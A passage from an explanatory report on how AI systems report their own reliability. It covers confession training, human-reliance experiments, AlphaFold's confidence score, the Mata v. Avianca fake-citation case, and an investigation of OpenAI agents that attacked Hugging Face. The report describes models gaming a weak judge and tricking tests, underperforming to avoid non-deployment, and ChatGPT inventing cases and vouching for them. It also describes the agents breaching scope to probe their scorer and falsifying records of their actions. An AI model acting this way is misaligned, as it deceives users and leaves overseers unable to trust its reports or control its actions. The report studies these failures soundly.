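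If the assistant always takes "thirty days" to mean thirty working days, this kind of training could leave its confidence high. The supplier might correct that with enough similar contracts whose outcomes are known, because the model could learn that it often gets notice periods wrong, but it might remain overconfident about tax. Predictions that follow consistency can still be useful. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions followed consistency and still had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. Such predictions would help the manager choose which answers to check, but they would not reveal the errors the assistant always makes.

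### Confessions

RLCR needs an answer key, which many tasks lack. For example, there is no answer key for whether an assistant read a whole contract or followed every instruction in a long request. OpenAI's confession training uses another model's judgment instead of an answer key.

After giving its main answer, the model receives a request for a report. According to OpenAI, the report lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether the answer followed each, and lists the uncertainties and difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores only the report, for completeness and accuracy, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting the cheating.

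The judge can make mistakes, so a false confession might also earn a reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. They imagine a programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests, so cheating gives the higher expected reward. In the confession, the model could lie again and fool the judge half the time, or it could show exactly how it tricked the tests, which the judge can check easily. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty gives the higher expected reward.

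The argument depends on the judge being better at recognising true admissions than the model is at getting false denials accepted. This is plausible when a trick leaves evidence in the code. It is less certain when the judge has little to check, such as when the assistant admits that it skimmed a section of a contract.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their length. During training, the judge missed more and more of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted almost every failure. Barak and colleagues explain that the judge could verify a miscount once the confession had pointed it out.

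The experiment shows that a confession can stay accurate while the answer becomes more deceptive. It does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding confessions, because OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with a model that learned the same trick without confession training. Such a model might also have admitted the miscount when asked.

### How often confessions miss a failure

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it failed to comply, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, which is the probability, averaged over the tests, that the model failed to comply and did not confess. The rate is therefore a share of all responses, not only of failures. At that rate, 1,000 responses would include 44 unconfessed failures, which would be 10% of all failures if the model had failed 440 times, but 44%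 if it had failed 100 times.

Particle News' *OpenAI tests confession channel to get AI models to admit misbehavior* gives an average confession probability of 74.3%, and a rate of at least half in 11 of the 12 tests. The average is probably the share of failures that the model confessed, which would mean it left about a quarter unconfessed. If the failure rate were roughly 17%, 1,000 responses would include 171 failures, and the model would confess 127. Ignoring false confessions, 44 of the 873 responses without a confession would be failures, so the estimated chance of failure would fall from 17% to 5% when the model confessed nothing. This is a rough calculation from averages, and ordinary use may differ greatly from tests built to provoke failures.

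Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Each test was for a particular kind of bad behaviour, and a separate model sorted the confessions into five categories.

| What the confession says about the behaviour | Good if it occurred | Good if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the model to fail a named objective | Yes | No |
| It occurred, but caused no failure | No | No |
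| The model is unsure whether it occurred | No | No |
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| It did not occur | No | Yes |

When the behaviour had not occurred, the model's confessions were mostly good even before training, and training changed them little. When it had occurred, training made the model much more likely to link the behaviour to a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Such confessions would be more useful to a reader deciding whether to reject an answer.

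The results appeared to get worse on one test in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it did this to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the omission matters because an engineer would respond very differently to deliberate underperformance than to a lack of ability.

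### Mistakes and questions that confessions leave out

OpenAI found that when confessions failed, it was usually because the model was confused: the instructions were ambiguous, or it had not realised that it had made a mistake. A confession could reveal that an assistant read only the first twenty pages of a contract, but probably not that it misread clause 14. OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and that it tested the method on a small scale.

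Confessions also follow a fixed set of questions, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer them all honestly and still leave out a problem they don't cover. A reasoning trace isn't limited to those questions, so it may reveal something unexpected. The researchers compared confessions and traces as evidence for a monitor, using tests that included planted hints and biases. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with traces, although adding confessions sometimes helped. The comparison was not entirely fair to confessions, because they are meant to report whether the model broke an instruction, not what influenced its answer.

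A confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor because it still has access to the internal activity from its original answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model had answered without a reasoning trace. But Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, so the confessions may come only from carefully rereading the text.

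Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questions whether confession training has made models more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's tests encouraged it to misbehave in its answers but not to lie about them afterwards. OpenAI's researchers looked for deliberate omissions in its confessions before and after training and found none. Marks therefore suspects the model learned to write more thorough reports. He considers that worthwhile, but it would not show that the training can stop a model from lying.

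Marks's group trained models on honest self-reports in situations where they would otherwise have lied. Average honesty in five unfamiliar settings rose from 27% to 52%, even though the models in three of those settings had been trained to lie. The group also tried to create a part of the output that would always be honest, an idea similar to confessions. None of these attempts did better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking for an honest reply.

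Gabriel Wu, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the model had probably not just learned to score well with the training judge, because the test judge checked for specific misbehaviour and had different instructions. He accepted that longer confessions might receive credit more often, and that false confessions had increased slightly on some tests. He argued that working harder to find the truth is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

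Wu's argument works when a manager's assistant has overlooked an instruction, because a more careful check would find the problem whatever the motive. It is weaker if the assistant has learned to hide something. Marks proposes testing confession training in a setting where a model without that training lies in its confessions, which would show whether the training can correct deliberate concealment.

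## Experiments with people who see the system's confidence

A truthful confession or a well-calibrated percentage is useful only if the reader responds to it sensibly. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A system's reports can be accurate without people responding this way, so testing for appropriate reliance requires experiments with people.

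### How the experiments score reliance

In the usual experiment, people answer questions with advice from an AI system. One group sees only the advice, while other groups also see a confidence figure, a hedge or an explanation. The researchers know which advice is right, and they count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether people can tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two people each accept 60 of its answers. One accepts all 60 right answers, while the other accepts 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, as someone choosing at random would on average. Similarly, a warning that makes people accept fewer answers of both kinds has made them more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

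Some researchers show people an AI's answer before any accompanying information, to measure the effect of each separately. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles to solve alone, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants would probably have done better if they had always copied its answers.

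### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

A model's confidence can predict its accuracy fairly well without its users ever seeing that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compares models' confidence in their answers with that of people who read the answers and the models' ordinary explanations. Expected calibration error was much higher for the people than for the models on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

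Steyvers calls this difference the calibration gap (UC Irvine, 2025). He also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiments as evidence that even explanations that add no information can raise people's confidence in wrong answers. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) says the experiments also found that people's judgments may come closer to the model's when the model reports its internal confidence. This can help only as far as the internal confidence is informative.

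Many chat answers contain no percentage, so users have to go by the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that the same wording can have different effects in different languages. They tested bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each pair of languages. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants never saw the AI's answer, so they had only the wording and their own knowledge to go on.

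| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a reply that sounded certain | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| "Overreliance risk" (the product) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak ones such as "I think". This did not make Japanese speakers safer, because they relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. A hedge that would prompt an English reader to check an answer might not prompt a Japanese reader to do so.

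The researchers calculated the overreliance risk in the last row, rather than observing it, by multiplying people's reliance on geography questions by the model's error rate on exam questions. This assumes that people rely on confident wrong answers as often as on confident right ones. The Japanese figure is 1.57 times the English one, owing more to the model's higher error rate (a factor of 1.32) than to people's greater reliance (1.19). The figure covers only replies that sound certain, so it does not show how often Japanese speakers would accept wrong answers overall.

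### Metacognitive sensitivity

Lee and colleagues argue that people need to know how much attention a system's confidence deserves. They propose that AI systems report their metacognitive sensitivity. This is psychologists' term for discrimination, which AUROC measures. A system that gets more questions right tends to have higher sensitivity, so psychologists also divide meta-*d*′, which measures how well confidence tracks success, by *d*′, which measures skill at the task. The ideal value of this ratio, meta-*d*′/*d*′, is 1 at any level of skill.

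Lee and colleagues present no new data, and their main evidence comes from experiments with pairs of people. In experiments that Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010, two observers judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast, and they discussed the answer when they disagreed. Combining their judgments helped when both were about equally good at the task, but when one was much better, the pair did worse than that person alone. The results fitted a model in which the partners tell each other how confident they are. In a later study, pairs with higher average sensitivity gained more from working together. Lee and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether reporting an AI system's sensitivity helps people more than reporting its accuracy.

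Their argument implies that a less accurate assistant can be more helpful if its confidence shows which answers to doubt. Suppose the manager can choose one of two assistants to help judge 100 contracts, and would judge 72 of them correctly without help.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right alone | AUROC | Right with the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% on all 100 (80 right) | 80 | 0.5 | 80 |
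| E | 96% on 50 (48 right); 44% on 50 (22 right) | 70 | about 0.81 | 84 |

Assistant D gives no sign of which answers are wrong, so the manager does best by accepting them all. With assistant E, the manager accepts the 50 confident answers, of which 48 are right, and reads the other 50 contracts. The manager reads contracts with 72% accuracy and so gets 36 of those right, for a total of 84.

Assistant E is better only if the manager gets more than 32 of the 50 doubtful contracts right. If the wording is so vague that the manager gets only 28 right, the total is 76, and assistant D is better. Similarly, in a 2020 experiment cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people accepted confident recommendations more often than doubtful ones, as they should, but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases that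 the AI found hard. The contract example also leaves out side letters and other private knowledge, which can make even calibrated confidence misleading, as the theorem on human alignment showed.

How to present sensitivity to users is unclear, since few people would know what to do with a meta-*d*′ of 3.2. Lee and colleagues suggest a scale like a thermometer, or five to ten minutes of training in which people watch one system with high sensitivity and one with low. They also ask whether an outside monitor should supply the figure, because a system's report about its own confidence may be biased too.

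### Scores for words, claims and whole answers

A system can attach its confidence to a whole answer or to parts of it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in an experiment with 192 people who had no medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed responses from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the conclusion, with a score for each claim. The fourth saw the response with its uncertain words shaded red.

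| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each claim | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading made people more willing to accept answers without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones. Because the shading came from token probabilities, a false statement in predictable wording would have little red shading, which may have reassured some participants.

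The diagram of claims did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the response without looking elsewhere. If so, the reduced checking is worrying, because the model that wrote the answer also supplied the scores. Accuracy did not differ reliably between any of the groups, so the experiment gave no evidence that reduced checking harmed accuracy or that any display improved it.

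The comparison varied more than the level of detail. The whole-response score was the model's stated confidence, the word scores were token probabilities, and the diagram added arguments against the conclusion. The researchers defend this as realistic because each level of detail needs its own method. They also used the scores as the methods produced them, without selecting accurate ones, so more accurate scores might have produced a better result.

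### Probabilities or explanations

Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations in two more experiments, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on six of every ten questions. The table shows the results for logic questions from the American law school admission test, for which ChatGPT-5 gave the advice. To correct wrong advice, a participant had to reject the AI's answer and choose the right one.

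| Support | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the model's explanations did better than the AI alone (60%), possibly because a reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the question. Even these participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The paper gives the same test statistics for corrections and for accuracy, so one set is probably a copying error.

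Explanations had no advantage over probabilities on the visual puzzles. People who saw the model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems.

Cohen and colleagues then applied a mechanical rule to the answers from the probability group. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were far apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It got 69.5% of the puzzles right, while the participants, who saw the same probabilities, got 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so this result may overstate how well it works. Still, it suggests that people did not fully use the useful information in the probabilities. A supplier might therefore help the manager more by setting aside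 the doubtful contracts for review than by printing a percentage beside each one.

### Hedges on the right and wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much a hedge's value depends on where it appears. In their puzzle, a person sees the finished pattern and tells an AI system which piece to place next. The person cannot see the available pieces, so an instruction to place "the pink piece" may lead the system to choose the wrong pink one. The study had 210 people read recorded exchanges and decide whether to accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

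| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

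People who saw only the original messages could not tell right placements from wrong ones. Adding hedges to about half of the wrong placements, and to none of the right ones, helped about as much as letting people see the board. Choosing which placements to hedge required the answer key, so the result shows how much ideal hedging could help.

In a realistic version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. Of the 42 hedges, 29 (about 69%) were on wrong placements and 13 were on right ones. Around 64% of all placements were wrong, so random hedges would have done almost as well.

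Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right placements by 18.5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 6.9. Since 36% of the placements were right, this works out to about 54% good decisions with the hedges and 56% without, so people became more cautious but no more accurate. Acceptance of wrong placements without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. This could be chance, but a person who has seen several hedges might reasonably take the absence of one as a good sign.

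The wording of a hedge matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

The precise description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points, although it didn't state the system's confidence, because people could compare it with the instruction. An assistant that quotes clause 14 in full lets the manager make a similar comparison.

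### Error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues measure how well a model's written justification supports this kind of comparison. They call the property error verifiability: how far a justification enables a reader to judge correctly whether the answer is right. Their score rests on two judgments of each answer, one without the justification and one with it. They divide the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgment without the justification was correct. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of correct judgments with the justification:

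*v* = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

Giving the groups equal weight keeps readers from scoring well just because the model is usually right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly. But that reader judges every answer correctly in the two groups of right answers and none correctly in the two groups of wrong ones, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

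The researchers followed two small open models through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but error verifiability changed little. For one model, raters who saw the justification at first recognised 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without it. This fell to 60.2% after the model was trained on people's preferences between responses. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because raters missed more of those models' wrong answers.

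Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, which removes awkwardness that might have revealed an error. That fits the results, but they may also arise because a stronger model fails mostly on hard questions, where errors are harder for anyone to spot. Grouping the answers by the first judgment controls for some, but not necessarily all, of this difference in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing raters identical justifications from different models, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

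Rewriting the justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, and neither did making the least confident answers sound uncertain. The best result usually came from hedging all of the answers or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging only the least confident answers should have worked best if those were the wrong ones, but the models were often confident when they were wrong, as in the puzzle experiment.

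Two methods did improve the score, and both added information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the scores of the three models tested by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086, but it requires a stronger model, which the user could ask directly instead.

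Other language models made nearly all of these judgments. The researchers compared them with those of 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. They could probably work out many of the problems themselves, so the justifications added little.

### Short sessions and professional users

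Villavicencio and colleagues and Poelitz and colleagues both recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for sessions of about 24 minutes. The participants had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer, unlike a lawyer who relies on a chatbot when filing a brief. They also had little opportunity to learn how reliable the system's confidence scores were, because eight questions are too few to show how often answers with a score of 90% are right. More experience could change people's behaviour considerably. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the accuracy people observed influenced their acceptance of advice more than the system's stated confidence did.

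The AI systems in these experiments were also wrong unusually often, on 40% to 64% of the questions, and this affects which displays look useful. If 95% of the placements in the puzzle experiment had been right and people had kept the same rates of acceptance, the share of good decisions would have been about 77% with the description alone and 60% with the realistic hedges. That is a loss of about 17 points, compared with two in the actual experiment. People might also check less when errors are rare, which would make them more likely to accept each error.

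Professionals may respond differently. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs so that participants would not simply answer from their own knowledge. Lee and colleagues cite studies of skin cancer and chest X-rays in which doctors with AI support did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, but as evidence for AI support in general, not for showing a confidence figure. Experts are better able than laypeople to take over the doubtful cases, which was the source of assistant E's advantage. But experts may also be surer of their first opinion. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to give professionals real cases with known outcomes and show the system's confidence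 to a random half of the professionals.

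## Self-reported reliability in real use

Professionals already act on what AI systems report about their own reliability, and a few cases are publicly documented in detail. The most successful is from structural biology.

### AlphaFold's confidence in a protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of residues and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Biologists use the score to decide which parts of a prediction to rely on.

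The score predicts another number, lDDT (local distance difference test), which anyone with an experimental structure can calculate. For each residue, the test takes the distances to all other residues within 15 ångströms, an ångström being a ten-millionth of a millimetre. It then finds the share of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares:

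lDDT = 100 × ¼ (*f*₀.₅ + *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₄).

If a residue has 40 neighbours and the prediction gets 20, 30, 36 and 40 of the distances right at the four tolerances, its lDDT is about 79.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* how the program learned to predict this number. In training, it predicted structures that experimenters had already solved, so the true lDDT of every residue was known. A small part of the network assigned probabilities to 50 bands of lDDT, each two points wide, and received a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule, based on the probability it gave the correct band. pLDDT is the average over these bands, weighted by their probabilities. AlphaFold calculates this figure directly, whereas a chatbot writes its 90% as text.

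The developers compared the score (pLDDT) with measured accuracy (lDDT) on 10,795 protein chains newer than any in the training data. The best-fitting line was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a chain with a score of 90 had an expected accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so individual chains still varied a good deal around the line. Users usually read the score in four bands.

| pLDDT | Label | Usual interpretation |
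|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Backbone accurate, side chains usually accurate too |
| 70 to 90 | Confident | Backbone usually right, side chains less certain |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Very low | Ignore the predicted shape; the region may have no fixed shape |

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. AlphaFold gave 36% of residues a confidence score above 90 out of 100 and 22% a score between 70 and 90. Lower scores marked the remaining 42% as less reliable, so the score does distinguish some parts of a prediction from others.

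AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure can be wrong even where it reports high confidence. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with X-ray crystallography data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. In the highest-confidence parts, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures. About 10% of those parts had errors serious enough to rule out detailed uses such as drug design.

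pLDDT does not measure some of these errors. It concerns distances between nearby residues, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 while the angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold has a separate score for this kind of error. Many proteins also change shape when they bind another molecule, and pLDDT does not show which shape the program has predicted.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules, and it gives each atom a confidence score. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues) reports that the system can predict orderly structure in regions that have none. The previous version drew these regions as loose ribbons, which biologists could easily recognise. The false structure usually gets a low score, but users who ignore the score no longer have the ribbons to warn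 them. DeepMind partly restored the ribbons by adding an earlier version's predictions to the training data.

In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested the binding predictions of AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on about 2,600 recent structures. The predictions became less accurate as the structures became less like those in the training data. A biologist working on a new kind of drug target should therefore check how well the confidence score performs on such targets rather than assume that the 2021 results carry over.

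### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, received a much less dependable report when he asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had given him were real. He represented Roberto Mata in a personal injury suit against the airline Avianca, which argued that Mata had sued too late. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, by the judge in the case (Castel, 2023), describes what followed.

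Schwartz had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT. He first told it to "argue that" the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT agreed but cited no cases. When he asked for supporting cases, and then for more, ChatGPT made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document without reading any of the decisions it cited, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

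Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", about one of the invented cases. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it. The record doesn't establish whether Schwartz relied on this answer, because the screenshots of the exchange are undated and he gave two accounts of them. In May, he told the court that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had relied on it. In June, he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the reply had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

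On either account, the assurance gave the lawyer no good reason to trust the case. ChatGPT had generated both the case and the assurance as plausible text, and the lawyer had no record of how often such assurances had been right.

Schwartz could have settled the matter quickly by entering the citation on free websites he knew of. He testified that he had looked for Varghese and failed to find it. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. The citation for Varghese leads to a different decision by a different court, and its docket number belongs to another case. The text of Varghese is also inconsistent, beginning as a claim over one man's death and continuing as a complaint by another man who was denied a seat on an overbooked flight.

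When the court demanded copies in April, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They admitted the truth a month later. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done when Avianca first challenged the cases.

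Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. The researcher Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and, according to a blog post by the software vendor Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Judges have also become less patient. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse". The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite fake citations because they were right on the merits.

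### Agents that report on their own work

A coding or research agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did. The person who set the task may have to redo some of the work to confirm that the tests passed or that the sources support the conclusion.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, estimates how often a model's account of its work misleads people in ordinary use. A monitor read the reasoning traces behind a sample of ChatGPT traffic and looked for replies that misrepresented what the model had done or concluded. It flagged 4.8% of replies from o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. In a test with impossible coding tasks, the rates were about 47% and 17%, which shows how much the rate depends on the task. OpenAI has released several newer models since, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents. The monitor would also have missed any false claim that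 left no sign in the trace.

In a more recent case, experts depended on such summaries. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

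METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists several mistakes made by the AI agents used for its analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive conduct without making clear that it was deceptive, yet another agent asked to review that account suggested that it might have made the conduct sound too serious. Another account described an agent that seemed to decide on a drastic step, but did not make clear whether the analysis agent had confirmed that the step took place.

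The review of the misleading account shows a weakness in having one copy of a model check another, because both may share the same bias. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

The researchers could check some of the work against outside evidence. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 of them to test the reconstruction. To find out how complete the transcripts were, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They had no answer key for questions of judgment, such as whether an agent had meant to deceive, and spot checks were slow because both the transcripts and the analyses were hard to interpret.

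Better instructions improved the results somewhat, but the researchers still expected that errors remained. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found, though nobody had that much time. They could not have studied so many transcripts in six days without the analysis agents, so they used the agents' reports and lowered their confidence in the conclusions.

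### Reasoning records after the Hugging Face incident

The transcripts also contained the raw reasoning of the agents that carried out the attack. It served as their own account of what they were doing and why, though they had not written it for investigators.

The agents' written reasoning gave good evidence of what many of them knew. Agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and the researchers found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A log of actions could have shown the attack, but not that an agent had recognised the limit and decided to cross it.

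The agents' reasoning also suggested that most broke into the system mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them, rather than to steal the test answers. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Understanding it was the main motive for about 60%, though many also wanted solutions. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail.

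The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check. This mistake explains why they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer even though they had already worked out how to produce the expected answers and could have had full marks by submitting them. Their actions fit their written reasons, which makes those reasons more credible than they would be alone.

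The same mistaken belief led some agents to falsify their records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained an entry showing a command other than the one that ran, or fake output. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning traces, and one noted in its trace that a falsification had worked, so the traces were a useful check on the record of actions in this incident. That might not hold if future agents expect someone to read their traces.

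The transcripts were also incomplete. METR estimates that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the unauthorised message board they used to coordinate. Readers outside OpenAI can check even less, because the company let the researchers publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning and they had to paraphrase the others.

A larger difficulty is that the reason an agent writes down may not be what caused its action. The researchers could not test this by changing the supposed cause, as was done in the hint experiments. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so nobody could rerun it in the same situation with one thing changed, such as removing the other agents' encouragement. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they joined in so readily,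 but this was outside the scope of the investigation.

The researchers also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. They found between three and six, and none did so. Another search found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The finding that no agent alerted anyone is persuasive, since an alert would have left a trace in the agents' actions. The finding about hiding depends on agents writing down their intention to hide and on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising it. That model also powered about 5% of the agents, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

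One of the investigators concluded, in a thread archived by The Code, that they had gained a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on some important topics, but expected such work to get harder. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover this too, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

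### Why AlphaFold's score works best

The four kinds of report differ in how precisely their meaning is fixed and in what can be used to check them.

| Report | What it means | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's pLDDT | Expected lDDT of one residue | Experimental structure |
| ChatGPT's assurance that a case is real | Clear claim, no stated probability | Court records |
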